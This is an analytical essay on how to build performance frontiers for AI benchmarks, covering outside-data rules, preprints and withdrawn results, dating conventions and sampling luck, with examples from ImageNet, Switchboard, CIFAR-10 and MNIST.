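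By 2012, IBM's deep networks had improved to an error of 16.4% on the Fisher part of RT03S (Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau, 2012, *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models*). That beats BBN's 17.9%, but probably not IBM's own system from 2004. The 2004 system's error was 16.1% on the whole test, which corresponds to about 13% on the Fisher part if its error was about a sixth lower there, as BBN's was.

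The restricted comparison is still good evidence about methods. Yu and colleagues kept the speech and the procedure the same, so they could attribute the gain to the network. Hinton and colleagues report that on Google's voice-input task, a deep network had an error of 12.3% and a mixture system had 16.0%, even though the mixture system was trained on far more speech. Outsiders couldn't compete on that task, however, because it used Google's private recordings.

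The open rule is the right one for a frontier of the best available performance. Under that rule, the frontier on these public telephone tests improves slightly in 2011 or not at all.

### Records with a qualifier

Researchers often announce a record with a condition attached. Hinton and colleagues report a 17.5% error rate on Dev-04f, a broadcast news test, and call it the best result to date for an acoustic model trained on 50 hours of data. In this system, a deep network supplied the input features for a mixture model. They also report a 16.0% error rate for an ordinary mixture system trained on 430 hours.

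The size of the training set also affects how much the deep network seems to help. Its features lowered the error by 1.3 points with 50 hours of training data, from 18.8% to 17.5%, but by only 0.5 points with 430 hours, from 16.0% to 15.5%. Combining the two 50-hour systems gave 16.4%, so the 17.5% is a record only under the unstated condition that combinations don't count.

The 2012 preprint that introduced dropout makes similar claims. Its CIFAR-10 result was the best without transformed (shifted, mirrored or otherwise altered) copies of the training photographs. Its TIMIT result was the best among methods that don't use the speaker's identity, which rules out speaker adaptation. Such restrictions make it easier to see what a new technique contributes, because competing methods can't benefit from other tricks.

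Restrictions designed for one benchmark can have absurd effects on another. AlexNet trained on random crops and mirror images of the ImageNet contest's photographs, which increased the number of training examples by a factor of 2,048. A ban on transformed images would remove AlexNet from the ImageNet frontier. Since the copies contain no new photographs, it makes more sense to treat them as part of the training method than as extra data.

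A record claimed under a condition, such as "without speaker adaptation", belongs on an open frontier only if it also beats every result that doesn't meet the condition. It can go on a restricted frontier if the analyst applies the same condition to all earlier results, which may take some investigation. Authors who claim such a record usually name the previous best result under the same condition, but they may have missed a better one.

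Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible frontiers, so the five conditions of extra speech, extra text, speaker adaptation, multiple passes and system combination give 2⁵ = 32. With that many, a decent new system has a good chance of leading on at least one. The analyst should therefore choose the conditions before checking which systems lead under them.

### Outside data after 2012

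ILSVRC published outside-data results in 2013 but kept them out of the official competition. In 2014 it gave them separate tracks. The best classification errors were:

| Contest | Supplied data only | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 11.4% |

The reversal in 2014 is more likely due to the strongest teams entering the track without outside data than to extra data becoming harmful. Russakovsky and colleagues list four teams with outside-data classification scores that year, compared with at least 20 that used only the supplied images. Orange Labs entered both tracks and did slightly better with outside data, with an error of 14.8% instead of 15.2%. Clarifai had gained 0.5 points from outside data in 2013.

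The open frontier includes both columns, because its rules permit outside data but don't require it. It therefore falls to 6.7% in 2014, while a curve drawn from the outside-data column alone would be flat from 2013 to 2014. The open frontier can never be worse than a frontier with stricter rules on the same test, because every result that meets the stricter rules is also eligible for the open frontier.

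"Outside data" also covers very different amounts of material. The winner of the 2014 outside-data classification track used a tool that finds possible objects in an image. The tool's developers had trained it on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of about 22,000 images. Adobe's team used 2,000 additional ImageNet categories in the track for locating objects. AlexNet's pre-trained networks were trained on 15 million images. A results table should give the source and size of the extra data, since recording only "yes" would group all three together.

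In object detection, where higher scores are better, the best score in 2014 was 43.9% in the track that allowed outside data and 37.2% in the track that didn't. Most teams using outside data had simply added the images from ILSVRC's own classification task. The best score in 2013 was 22.6%, so the improvement in one year was 21.3 points with outside data and 14.6 without. The extra data probably explains only part of the difference between the tracks, since the University of Amsterdam team, which entered both, gained 3.4 points from it.

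On Switchboard, the effect of the rule grew as researchers learned to use more data with deep networks. By 2015, the best result Saon and colleagues list for a system trained only on Switchboard speech was 10.4% on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00. Their own system, trained on 1,975 hours of speech, reached 8.0%. Better language models, some trained on large collections of news text, accounted for most of the last 1.3 points of that improvement.

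*Deep Speech* is an extreme case of a record that depended on extra training data. With 300 hours of training speech, the network had an error of 25.9% on the whole of Hub5'00, slightly worse than the 25.8% of the older mixture system listed beside it, so it would not have set a record under a 300-hour limit. With 2,300 hours, its error was about 16%, which beat the previous record by 2.4 points.

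More training data doesn't always help. Saon and colleagues list another system whose error rose from 14.3% to 15.0% on the Switchboard part of the test when its developers added the Fisher recordings, but fell from 26.0% to 23.0% on the other part, which has calls between friends and relatives. A restricted score can therefore be the record on one part of a test but not on another.

### Models trained on web-scale data

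The distinction between supplied and extra data is much less useful for models pre-trained on text or images from across the web. Many benchmarks for these models consist only of test questions, so all the training data is extra. If a benchmark does have a training set, limiting the frontier to systems trained only on it excludes most leading models. The curve may then flatten just because few people still train systems that way.

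Whether the training data includes the test matters more. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers of ILSVRC collected new test images that were not in the published ImageNet collection, so AlexNet's pre-training on that collection did not include them. But the organisers found the photographs on Flickr and through search engines, so training data copied later from much of the web may include some of them.

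Banning extra data doesn't guarantee that the test is independent of the training data either. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) gives the best published word error rate on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00 as 4.3%, and quotes that system's developers as acknowledging that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data. The test conversations themselves weren't used in training, but the shared speakers come from the standard Switchboard recordings, so a rule allowing only supplied data wouldn't remove the overlap.

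Outsiders can't tell what data some systems were trained on. Faria and colleagues tested commercial speech services from IBM, Google, Amazon and Microsoft alongside a baseline trained only on Switchboard and Fisher. They could not describe the commercial services' training data.

A practical solution is to replace the simple yes-or-no column for extra data with four possible entries.

| Training data | Example | Eligible for a supplied-data frontier? |
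|---|---|---|
| Supplied data only, including transformed copies | AlexNet, 16.4% | Yes |
| Named extra data, with source and amount | AlexNet, 15.3% | No |
| Web-scale data, described only in general terms | A model pre-trained on a web crawl | No |
| Not disclosed | A commercial speech service | No |

All four kinds are eligible for an open frontier. A separate column should record any known overlap between the training data and the test. If a model has trained on the test answers, its score should stay off both frontiers, because it may only show that the model remembers them. If an overlap is possible but unconfirmed, the frontier should be drawn with and without that record, as for any other uncertain row.

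## Preprints, revised papers and withdrawn results

Another deep network set a record on ImageNet data before AlexNet. On 3 July 2012, three months before the contest results came out, AlexNet's three authors and two colleagues posted a preprint reporting the lowest top-1 error yet on the 2010 test set. If preprints are eligible for the frontier, the 2012 break on that test set becomes two smaller steps, the first of which comes before the contest.

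### The dropout preprint

The preprint *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, the training technique that AlexNet also used. It reports a top-1 error of 42.4% for a single network. The previous best was 45.7%, from Sánchez and Perronnin in 2011, and the winner of the 2010 contest, an average of six models, had 47.2%. The AlexNet paper of December 2012 reported 37.5% on the same images.

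The next table sets the earlier pace at 1.5 points a year, based on the fall from 47.2% to 45.7%. It dates the preprint one year after the 2011 record and the AlexNet paper 0.4 years after the preprint.

| Rule | Record | Improvement (points) | Years since previous record | Excess years, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints excluded | AlexNet, 37.5% | 8.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Preprints included | Dropout preprint, 42.4% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
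| | AlexNet, 37.5% | 4.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

The two steps have the same total excess as the single jump, so including the preprint divides the break between them without reducing its total size. That holds only if the earlier pace stays at 1.5 points a year. Recalculating the pace with the preprint included gives 2.4 points a year, and AlexNet's own excess then drops to 1.6 years. AI Impacts would keep the old pace after a single surprise.

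Including the preprint doesn't make the older methods look better, because its network was closely related to AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers followed by two large fully connected ones, and the team averaged its predictions over the same ten crops. Training took about four days on one graphics card, somewhat less than AlexNet needed. The two steps are stages of one team's work over a few months.

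Without dropout, the team's network had an error of 48.6%, worse than both older systems. Dropout may not account for the whole 6.2-point difference, because the two networks were not the same. According to the appendix, the version without dropout lacked the two fully connected layers, which overfitted badly without it, although the main text describes those layers as part of both versions. The team had also chosen the design that worked best with dropout.

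The preprint gives no overall top-5 error in its main text or appendix, only a figure showing the network's five best guesses for a few test images. The top-5 frontier on the 2010 test set is therefore the same whether or not preprints count, with a single fall from 25.7% to 17.0%. Interpolating between those two records suggests that the preprint's network would have had a top-5 error of about 22%, which would split the 8.7-point fall into steps of about 3.5 and 5.2 points. Like any unpublished estimate, this figure is useful for a sensitivity check but is not included in the frontier.

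### Did small-image benchmarks break earlier?

By July 2012, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, had been posting preprints with record results on small images for more than two years. Their preprint *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (February 2011) reports an error of 19.51% on CIFAR-10, against a previous best of 20.40%. A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports an error of 11.21%, obtained by averaging eight networks.

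The comparisons in these papers also supply older results, which makes it possible to reconstruct the records before the large step.

| CIFAR-10 record | Date | Error | Deep network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Zhang | 2010 | 25.50% | No |
| Coates, Lee and Ng | 2010 | 20.40% | No |
| Cireşan and colleagues | February 2011 | 19.51% | Yes |
| Coates and Ng | Mid-2011 | 18.50% | No |
| Cireşan and colleagues | February 2012 | 11.21% | Yes, eight averaged |

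Benenson's list, *Classification datasets results*, lacks the 25.50%, 19.51% and 18.50% results, so it has no trend before 2012. In the fuller series, the record fell by 7.0 points in a year, between Yu and Zhang's paper and Coates and Ng's, which appeared at the 2010 and 2011 editions of the same conference. It then fell by another 7.3 points in about 0.6 years. This second drop exceeds the earlier trend by only 0.4 years on the raw scale, 1.0 on the logarithmic scale and 1.8 on the reciprocal scale.

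The record fell sharply in February 2012, but it had already been falling fast. The progress of 2010 and 2011 may partly reflect easy early gains on a new benchmark, since CIFAR-10 dates from 2009.

Excluding preprints would remove a deep network from this list. Its 19.51% appeared in a February 2011 preprint, and the conference version, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues' *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, has the same scores. But that version came out in July 2011, about two weeks after Coates and Ng presented their 18.50%, so the 19.51% would never have been a record. The 11.21% would only move from February to June 2012, when it appeared at a conference, still before the dropout preprint and the ILSVRC contest.

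The dropout preprint's own CIFAR-10 error, 15.6%, is not a record on an open frontier, because Cireşan and colleagues had reported 11.21% five months earlier by averaging eight networks. Whether it is a record on a single-model frontier is less clear. The four of those networks trained on unprocessed images had a mean error of 15.91%, and the best had 15.63%. The dropout network beats the mean but only ties with the best when errors are rounded to one decimal place.

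On MNIST, neural networks had held the record since 2003. In March 2010, the IDSIA team's preprint *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) lowered the record error rate from 0.39% to 0.35%. The team's February 2011 preprint has 0.35% again, which ties the record but doesn't set a new one. The February 2012 preprint has 0.23%, from an average of 35 networks.

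Benenson's MNIST list has no result between 0.35% and 0.23%. But Cireşan and colleagues include a 0.27% result in their comparison table, from a committee of networks they had presented in 2011. Adding it cuts the excess for 2012 from 2.6 years to 0.2 and gives the 2011 result an excess of 2.0 years. The apparent MNIST break of 2012 was mostly due to the missing result, although 0.27% and 0.23% differ by only four test images.

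The same paper shows why it's better to copy scores than claimed improvements. Its error rate on MNIST is 0.23%. The text calls this an improvement of at least 34%, which is the reduction from 0.35%. A summary table gives 41%, which is the reduction from 0.39%, the best result from other groups. The improvement is only 15% compared with the team's own 0.27%.

Deep networks were also winning vision contests before AlexNet. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which an average of several IDSIA networks outperformed people, who got 1.19% of the signs wrong. Schmidhuber co-wrote the IDSIA papers and has an interest in their reputation, but the dates and scores support the point.

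For small images, then, the method changed before 2012, and there is little sign of a sharp break. *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) also suggests there wasn't one. It plots the logarithm of the error for six image benchmarks, using crowdsourced results, and some of the trends are clearly straight lines. But crowdsourced lists can have gaps like those in Benenson's, so a straight line is weaker evidence than it looks.

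### One paper with two scores

The AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports top-1 and top-5 errors of 37.5% and 17.0% on the 2010 ImageNet test set, but the abstract on the conference's web page gives 39.7% and 18.9%. A frontier built from scores in abstracts will therefore show a smaller jump at AlexNet.

| Where the score comes from | Top-5 error | Improvement on 25.7% (points) | Excess years, raw | Excess years, logarithm | Excess years, reciprocal |
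|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 17.0% | 8.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| The abstract page | 18.9% | 6.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The abstract page differs from the paper in other ways too. It describes a network with 500,000 neurons, while the paper's network has 650,000, and it doesn't mention the 2012 contest. The abstract may predate the final experiments, but the conference doesn't explain the differences.

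The frontier should use the paper's figures, because its results table shows which system produced them and what the older systems scored. The abstract's figures, 39.7% and 18.9%, can go in a separate row marked as a conflict. They have no date of their own, so they shouldn't count as an intermediate record between the dropout preprint and the paper. ML Anthology, a database of papers, also lists them, but it reproduces the same abstract and so doesn't independently confirm them.

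### Rules for papers that change

Eckersley and Nasser's rule is to use the first version of a paper that contains a score. If a later version reports a better score, contributors still enter the original score with its original date. They can add the later version as a separate result if it is interesting or at the frontier.

Eckersley and Nasser also asked contributors to link to the exact version that first contained the score. The preprint site arXiv numbers its versions, so a link ending in "v3" shows that someone has checked the earlier ones, and a link without a number means the entry still needs checking.

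Suppose the first version of a preprint reports a 20% error in March, and a third version reports 16% in November. The EFF rules produce two entries, 20% in March and 16% in November. Giving the 16% the March date would place it eight months too early.

Eckersley and Nasser didn't always follow the notebook's own rules. They date the IDSIA preprint of March 2010 correctly, but give the February 2012 one its conference date, 16 June. They also date Coates, Lee and Ng's 20.40% to July 2011, five months after a preprint had already cited it and reported a better result.

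The rules cover scores that stay the same or improve, but not scores that get worse or disappear. In the notebook's ImageNet table, one row from April 2015 lists an error of 4.58% with "withdrawn" in place of the system's name. The paper came from Baidu, whose team had broken the test server's submission limit. A program that uses only dates and scores will still count this row as a record. It will then split the 3.1-point drop between the 2014 winner (6.7%) and the 2015 winner (3.6%) into two drops of about 2.1 and 1.0 points.

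### Should preprints count?

The case for excluding preprints is that perhaps nobody outside the team has examined them. Reviewers can object to an unfair comparison, ask how the team chose its settings, or notice that the text and appendix disagree about which layers a network had. The dropout preprint still has the word "URL" where a web address should be, an error a reviewer could have caught.

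Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so peer review is a weak check on reported scores. Repeating the ImageNet experiment in the dropout preprint would have taken four days of computing for one network, plus setup. The IDSIA scores from February 2011 came through review unchanged, and AlexNet's conflicting scores are on the website of a peer-reviewed conference. These are only two cases, but they show that publication at a conference doesn't settle which number is right.

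It makes more sense to judge a result by who calculated the score and whether anyone else could check it than by whether it was peer reviewed. A strict rule against unreviewed results would also exclude contest pages, including the one with AlexNet's 16.4%, even though the organisers scored those predictions themselves on hidden labels.

The dropout preprint meets that standard fairly well. The labels of the 2010 test set were public, and Hinton and colleagues trained their networks with publicly available software. They also report choosing the design on separate validation data before using the test set. The later AlexNet results, including those on hidden labels, make the 42.4% easy to believe.

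The one drawback of including preprints is that few vision researchers posted them before 2012, so the rule gives some groups' results earlier dates and leaves others at their conference dates. Still, a network with an error of 42.4% existed in July 2012, so the main frontier should include preprints, with a second curve that excludes them.

### When a score is corrected or withdrawn

Including preprints makes it more important to have a rule for corrections. The following one extends the EFF's.

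| What happens later | What goes on the main frontier |
|---|---|
| A new version repeats the score | One result, with the first version's date |
| A new version has a better score | Both results, each with its own date |
| The authors find a mistake in the scoring | The corrected score, with the original date |
| The authors find a fault in the training and train the system again | Only the new score, with the new version's date |
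| The authors or organisers withdraw the score | Nothing |
| The authors withdraw the paper without giving a reason | Nothing, but a second curve includes the score |

The date of a corrected score depends on what was wrong. If the team only miscounted the errors, the corrected score keeps the original date, because the system already performed at that level. If the training data included test images, the team has to train a new system, and that system's score gets a later date.

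The original row should stay in the results table in every case, with a note of what happened and when. After any correction, the analyst also has to rebuild the frontier from the full table, because a false record can keep real ones off the frontier. Suppose a preprint reports an error rate of 15% in March and another team reports 17% in June, which isn't a record. In September the first team finds a scoring mistake and corrects its 15% to 18%. The frontier is now 18% in March and 17% in June, so the second team's result is a record after all.

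The uncorrected frontier is the right one for some questions. Someone studying why researchers changed their plans that summer would want to know that they believed the record was 15%. The corrected scores are better for measuring the 2012 break, which depends on how well the systems actually performed.

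## Dating a record

A result can have half a dozen dates, but a frontier needs only one. AlexNet's dates range from a conference deadline in June 2012 to a journal reprint in June 2017. The choice matters because the excess-years formula uses dates twice, in the earlier rate of progress and in the time since the previous record. When there are only two earlier records, shifting a date by a few months can halve the size of the break or remove it.

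### AlexNet's dates

A team runs its experiment and submits the result to a contest, a conference or both. The contest organisers announce the scores. The paper may appear as a preprint, then at the conference, and sometimes years later in a journal. The table gives these dates for AlexNet, based on the timetables of the ImageNet contest and NIPS (2012), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper.

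| Date | Event | Score concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2012 | Deadline for submitting papers to NIPS | Perhaps 18.9% on the 2010 test set |
| 30 September 2012 | Contest deadline | 16.4% and 15.3% on the 2012 test set |
| 8 October 2012 | Participants receive preliminary results | The same |
| 12 October 2012 | Workshop in Florence, with a talk by the team | The same |
| 13 October 2012 | Organisers release the full results | The same |
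| 9 November 2012 | Deadline for the final version of the paper | 17.0% on the 2010 test set, and the contest scores |
| 3–6 December 2012 | Main conference sessions | The same |
| June 2017 | Journal reprint | The same |

The table lists no preprint because the team doesn't seem to have posted one for this paper, although the closely related dropout preprint came out on 3 July.

It has no experiment date either, but the contest timetable narrows the range. The organisers released the 2012 test images on 10 July, so the team must have produced the predictions behind the 16.4% between then and 30 September. File names sometimes help. The Xerox team's 2010 entry on ImageNet's results page is a file called "xrce_res_18aug.txt", which suggests the predictions were ready 12 days before that year's deadline.

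The NIPS deadline may also explain why AlexNet's abstract page has different scores from the paper. The contest organisers released the 2012 training data on 16 June, 15 days after papers were due, so the submitted version can't have included contest results. The conference's page for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* doesn't include them either, which suggests that the conference kept the abstract from the submitted version. If that inference is right, the team cut the error from 18.9% to 17.0% between June and November.

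AlexNet's scores were published on different dates. The organisers announced the results on the 2012 test set in October, and the 17.0% on the 2010 test set came out with the paper in December. Someone who treats AlexNet as one event could easily date the 17.0% to October, two months too early.

Databases can also introduce small errors. A community copy of Papers with Code dates the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, to 1 December 2012, two days before the conference began. The 1 is probably a placeholder for an unknown day in December. The error is harmless here, but a placeholder could put two results from the same month in the wrong order. Using the date of the paper's reprint in *Communications of the ACM* would be a much larger error, placing AlexNet four and a half years too late.

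Dates on organisers' own pages also need checking. ImageNet's news list for the 2012 contest gives "January 26, 2012" as the date the evaluation server opened to let people compare their results with the competition entries. There were no entries until that autumn, and the item sits between news from December 2012 and March 2013, so the year should clearly be 2013.

### The Switchboard network's dates

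Microsoft's team scored its deep network for telephone speech on test sets from old evaluations, so there was no contest deadline. The result appeared in three publications.

| Date | Publication | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Paper at Interspeech, a speech conference | The Switchboard results |
| 26 June–1 July 2012 | Short paper at ICML, a machine learning conference | A summary for a different audience |
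| November 2012 | Survey in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* | A comparison with other groups' results |

The dates in the second row come from the ICML call for papers. The ICML paper, by Yu and colleagues, cites the Interspeech paper as the source of the experiments, but its results table labels the deep network "this work". A person or program that reads only the table would mistake the 16.1% word error rate for a new result from 2012. The group had also tried the method on voice search in 2010, but that date applies to the method, not the Switchboard score.

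The speech recognition result had been public since 2011, at least nine months before AlexNet's scores in ILSVRC-2012. The survey by Hinton and colleagues came out within weeks of those scores. Dating the speech result from the survey would therefore make image and speech recognition seem to have broken from their trends together in the autumn of 2012.

### Rounding to whole years

Many results tables give only the year. Two results labelled 2011 and 2012 could be a day apart or almost two years apart, but the formula would treat the gap as one year in both cases.

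The three records on the ILSVRC-2010 test set are a good example. ImageNet (2010) announced the contest winner's 28.2% on 3 September 2010. Sánchez and Perronnin reported 25.7% at CVPR, whose main sessions began on 21 June 2011 (CVPR, 2011). AlexNet's 17.0% followed at NIPS, which began on 3 December 2012.

The error fell by 2.5 points and then by 8.7. With whole years, both gaps last one year:

8.7 ÷ (2.5 ÷ 1) − 1 = 2.5 excess years

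With months, the gaps are 9 months (0.75 years) and 18 months (1.5 years):

8.7 ÷ (2.5 ÷ 0.75) − 1.5 = 1.1 excess years

With exact days, they are 291 days (0.80 years) and 531 days (1.45 years):

8.7 ÷ (2.5 ÷ 0.80) − 1.45 = 1.3 excess years

With exact days, the excess is about 1.2 years, half of what the whole-year dates give. Rounding lengthened the first gap, which made the older methods look slower, and shortened the second, which made AlexNet seem to arrive sooner. The excess also falls on the other scales, from 3.5 to 2.1 years on the logarithmic scale and from 4.8 to 3.1 years on the reciprocal scale.

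Rounding has the opposite effect on the contest series. The 2011 contest ran later in the year than the 2010 one, with results released on 26 October 2011, so the gaps between the three announcements are 418 and 353 days. Using these exact gaps raises AlexNet's excess on the raw scale from 2.9 to 3.5 years. The contest deadlines also give 3.5 years, because the organisers always published results within two weeks of each deadline.

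Much of the apparent agreement between the contest series and the published series came from rounding dates to whole years. The two series had 2.9 and 2.5 excess years with rounded dates, but have 3.5 and 1.3 with exact dates.

### Why the middle date matters most

For the published series, the formula simplifies to:

excess years = 3.48 × first gap − second gap

The ratio of 3.48 is AlexNet's improvement divided by the previous one (8.7 ÷ 2.5). Dating AlexNet a month later reduces the excess by one month. Dating Sánchez and Perronnin's 2011 record a month later increases the excess by about four and a half months, because it lengthens the first gap and shortens the second. The excess therefore depends much more on the date of the 2011 record than on AlexNet's.

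That date is also the hardest to settle. CVPR's submission deadline was 11 November 2010, and final versions were due on 4 April 2011. The contest winner's predictions were due by 30 August 2010, so that date counts as both kinds of deadline. The next table applies several kinds of date to all three records.

| Kind of date | 2010 winner | Sánchez and Perronnin | AlexNet | Excess years, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
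| Calendar year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2.5 |
| First public | 3 September 2010 | 21 June 2011 | 3 December 2012 | 1.3 |
| Final version due | 30 August 2010 | 4 April 2011 | 9 November 2012 | 0.5 |
| Submission due | 30 August 2010 | 11 November 2010 | 1 June 2012 | −0.9 |

With submission dates, AlexNet arrives almost a year behind schedule. I wouldn't be appropriate to take that figure at face value.

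It assumes that the submitted papers already contained the final scores, which is doubtful for AlexNet. It also calculates the earlier pace, 12.5 points a year, from two results published 73 days apart by different teams using different methods. Nobody would have expected that pace to last.

The row is still useful because it shows a bias in the publication dates. The 2010 contest announced the first record four days after its deadline, but the second record took 222 days from submission to the CVPR conference, and the third took 185 days to reach NIPS. This difference lengthens the gap between the first two records, which makes the older methods appear to have improved more slowly than they did and inflates AlexNet's excess.

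### When the kind of date changes partway

A similar problem arises when an analyst dates older results by conference and newer ones by preprint. Conferences take place months after the work is done, while preprints appear almost immediately, so the gap between the last conference-dated record and the first preprint-dated one looks shorter than it was.

Suppose a field finishes its best system every January and the error rate falls by 2 points a year. Each paper reaches a conference that July. From 2013, teams also post preprints in January, and the analyst uses those dates instead.

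| System finished | Error | Date used | Years since previous record | Apparent pace (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 30% | July 2010 | | |
| January 2011 | 28% | July 2011 | 1.0 | 2 |
| January 2012 | 26% | July 2012 | 1.0 | 2 |
| January 2013 | 24% | January 2013 | 0.5 | 4 |
| January 2014 | 22% | January 2014 | 1.0 | 2 |

Only the dates have changed, but this makes progress seem to double in 2013. The 2013 record has an excess of 2 ÷ 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 years, which equals the delay that disappeared.

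With exact dates for every point, this error appears as a one-time jump, and the pace returns to normal at the next record. But an analyst who averages over a short period would see a faster rate. Over the 18 months from July 2012 to January 2014, the error rate falls by 4 points, or 2.7 points a year.

A gradual switch is harder to spot because it makes the trend slightly faster instead of leaving one suspiciously short gap. If the delay shrank by one month a year for six years, records would appear every 11 months instead of every 12, and the error would seem to fall by about 2.2 points a year over that period.

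Mixed dates can also change which results are records. Suppose one team finishes a system with a 24.5% error in November 2012 and publishes it at a conference in May 2013. Another team reaches 24% in January 2013 and posts a preprint immediately. The 24.5% result is then listed after the 24% result and never counts as a record, even though it was the best result for two months.

This can happen in the EFF notebook, for example. Eckersley and Nasser's first-version rule covers preprints, but their software also has a table that converts the name of a conference or journal into a date, so a result can get either kind of date depending on how someone entered it. Few vision researchers posted preprints before 2012, so the error would tend to make progress look faster in the years just after AlexNet.

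### A later break in object detection

Object detection, which requires a system to find and label the objects in an image, also had a break in its trend after 2012. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, introduced R-CNN, which applies a deep convolutional network to regions of an image that might contain an object. They wrote that earlier progress on PASCAL VOC, the standard benchmark, had plateaued. On the 2012 version of the benchmark, R-CNN scored 53.3% on the usual accuracy measure. This was more than 30% better in relative terms than the previous best, so the previous best must have been about 41% or lower.

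Girshick posted the first version of *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2014) on 11 November 2013, and the paper appeared at CVPR in June 2014, according to the conference's record. Depending on which date is used, deep networks transformed object detection either 13 months after the ILSVRC-2012 results, in 2013, or 20 months after, in 2014.

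The list of results that Eckersley and Nasser imported but skipped can be used to estimate the size of the break on the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC. If outside training data is allowed, the best score rises from 36.8% at a September 2010 conference to 40.4% at CVPR in June 2013, and then to 53.7% with R-CNN. The list may have gaps, but it is good enough to compare dating rules.

| Precision of dates | Excess years, R-CNN dated June 2014 | Excess years, R-CNN dated November 2013 |
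|---|---|---|
| Whole years | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Months | 9.2 | 9.7 |

R-CNN passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold when dates are recorded in whole years and misses it when they are recorded in months, whether the analyst uses the conference date or the preprint date. With dates in months, switching from the conference to the preprint adds only half a year to the size of the break. The choice between them therefore affects the date of the break much more than its size.

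The November 2013 date is right for the 53.7% score only if the first version of the preprint contained it. The preprint went through five versions; the second file was more than four times as large as the first, and the fifth version, from October 2014, added results from deeper networks. Until someone checks the versions, the score is best dated to between November 2013 and June 2014.

### Which date to use

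The right date depends on what the frontier is meant to show.

| Question | Date to use | AlexNet's 16.4% | Switchboard network's 16.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the capability exist? | The experiment, or the earliest deadline that the result met | Between 10 July and 30 September 2012 | By the Interspeech paper in 2011 |
| When did it become known? | The first public announcement or paper with the score | 12–13 October 2012 | Interspeech, 2011 |
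| When did other researchers accept it? | Peer-reviewed publication, as a rough guide | December 2012 | Interspeech, 2011 |

Acceptance is the hardest of these to date. Peer review shows only that a few reviewers found a paper good enough to publish, which is much weaker evidence than a change of opinion across the field. For AlexNet, the 2013 contest is better evidence, since the vast majority of entries used similar networks. For speech, the November 2012 survey shows broad support because it presents the shared views of groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. However, these groups had all developed deep networks themselves, so they weren't neutral.

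Whether mixed dates are a problem also depends on what the frontier is meant to show. If preprints let researchers learn about results six months sooner, a frontier of public knowledge should shift six months earlier. The same shift is an error on a frontier of when capabilities existed, because the systems didn't arrive any sooner.

For the 2012 break, the main frontier should use the date each score first became public, to the day where possible and otherwise to the month. Experiment dates would be better for measuring technical progress, but teams rarely publish them. A second curve should date every paper by its conference, even those with preprints, so that a change in posting habits can't create a speed-up. Contest results have no conference delay, so on the 2010 test set the analyst should also try dating by submission deadline. The estimated excess on that test set ranges from 2.5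 years to slightly below zero depending on the dating rule, so a single figure would be misleading without its rule.

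## Records produced by chance or repeated attempts

A test set is a sample of images, so a system's score depends partly on which images are in it. Frontiers are especially vulnerable to this kind of luck because a score that is better than the system's true error rate may become a record and stay on the frontier until something beats it, while an unluckily bad score never appears. The errors therefore don't cancel out, and the best score so far tends to overstate how good the best system is.

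### Sampling error on ILSVRC

Suppose that a system's true error rate, over an unlimited supply of similar images, is p. On a test set of n images, the measured error rate typically differs from p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For AlexNet's 16.4% on 100,000 images, this is √(0.164 × 0.836 ÷ 100,000) = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points.

Russakovsky and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which needs no formula. A program draws 100,000 images at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the system's error on this new set and repeats this at least 20,000 times. The 99.9% interval is the range that remains after discarding the highest 0.05% and the lowest 0.05% of the results.

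AlexNet's interval is 16.04% to 16.80%. The formula gives almost the same interval, 16.04% to 16.81%. The upper end of AlexNet's interval is almost 9 percentage points below the lower end of the runner-up's.

Both methods account only for chance in the selection of test images. They don't account for randomness in training, although the same network would also score slightly differently if trained from a different random starting point.

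### The best of many systems

The problem grows with the number of systems. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) describes a hypothetical contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will. In that case, the winner's accuracy would be at least 90% on a task where no method can be expected to do better than 50%.

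For N equally good, independent systems, the best score is on average c standard errors better than their true score, where

c = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other systems score below x. The factor N is there because any of the N systems could be the best. For 20 systems, c is 1.87.

| Equally good systems | Expected luck of the best (standard errors) | ILSVRC: 16.4% error, 100,000 images | CIFAR-10: 15.6% error, 10,000 images |
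|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.14 points | 0.42 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.22 points | 0.68 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.29 points | 0.91 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.38 points | 1.18 points |

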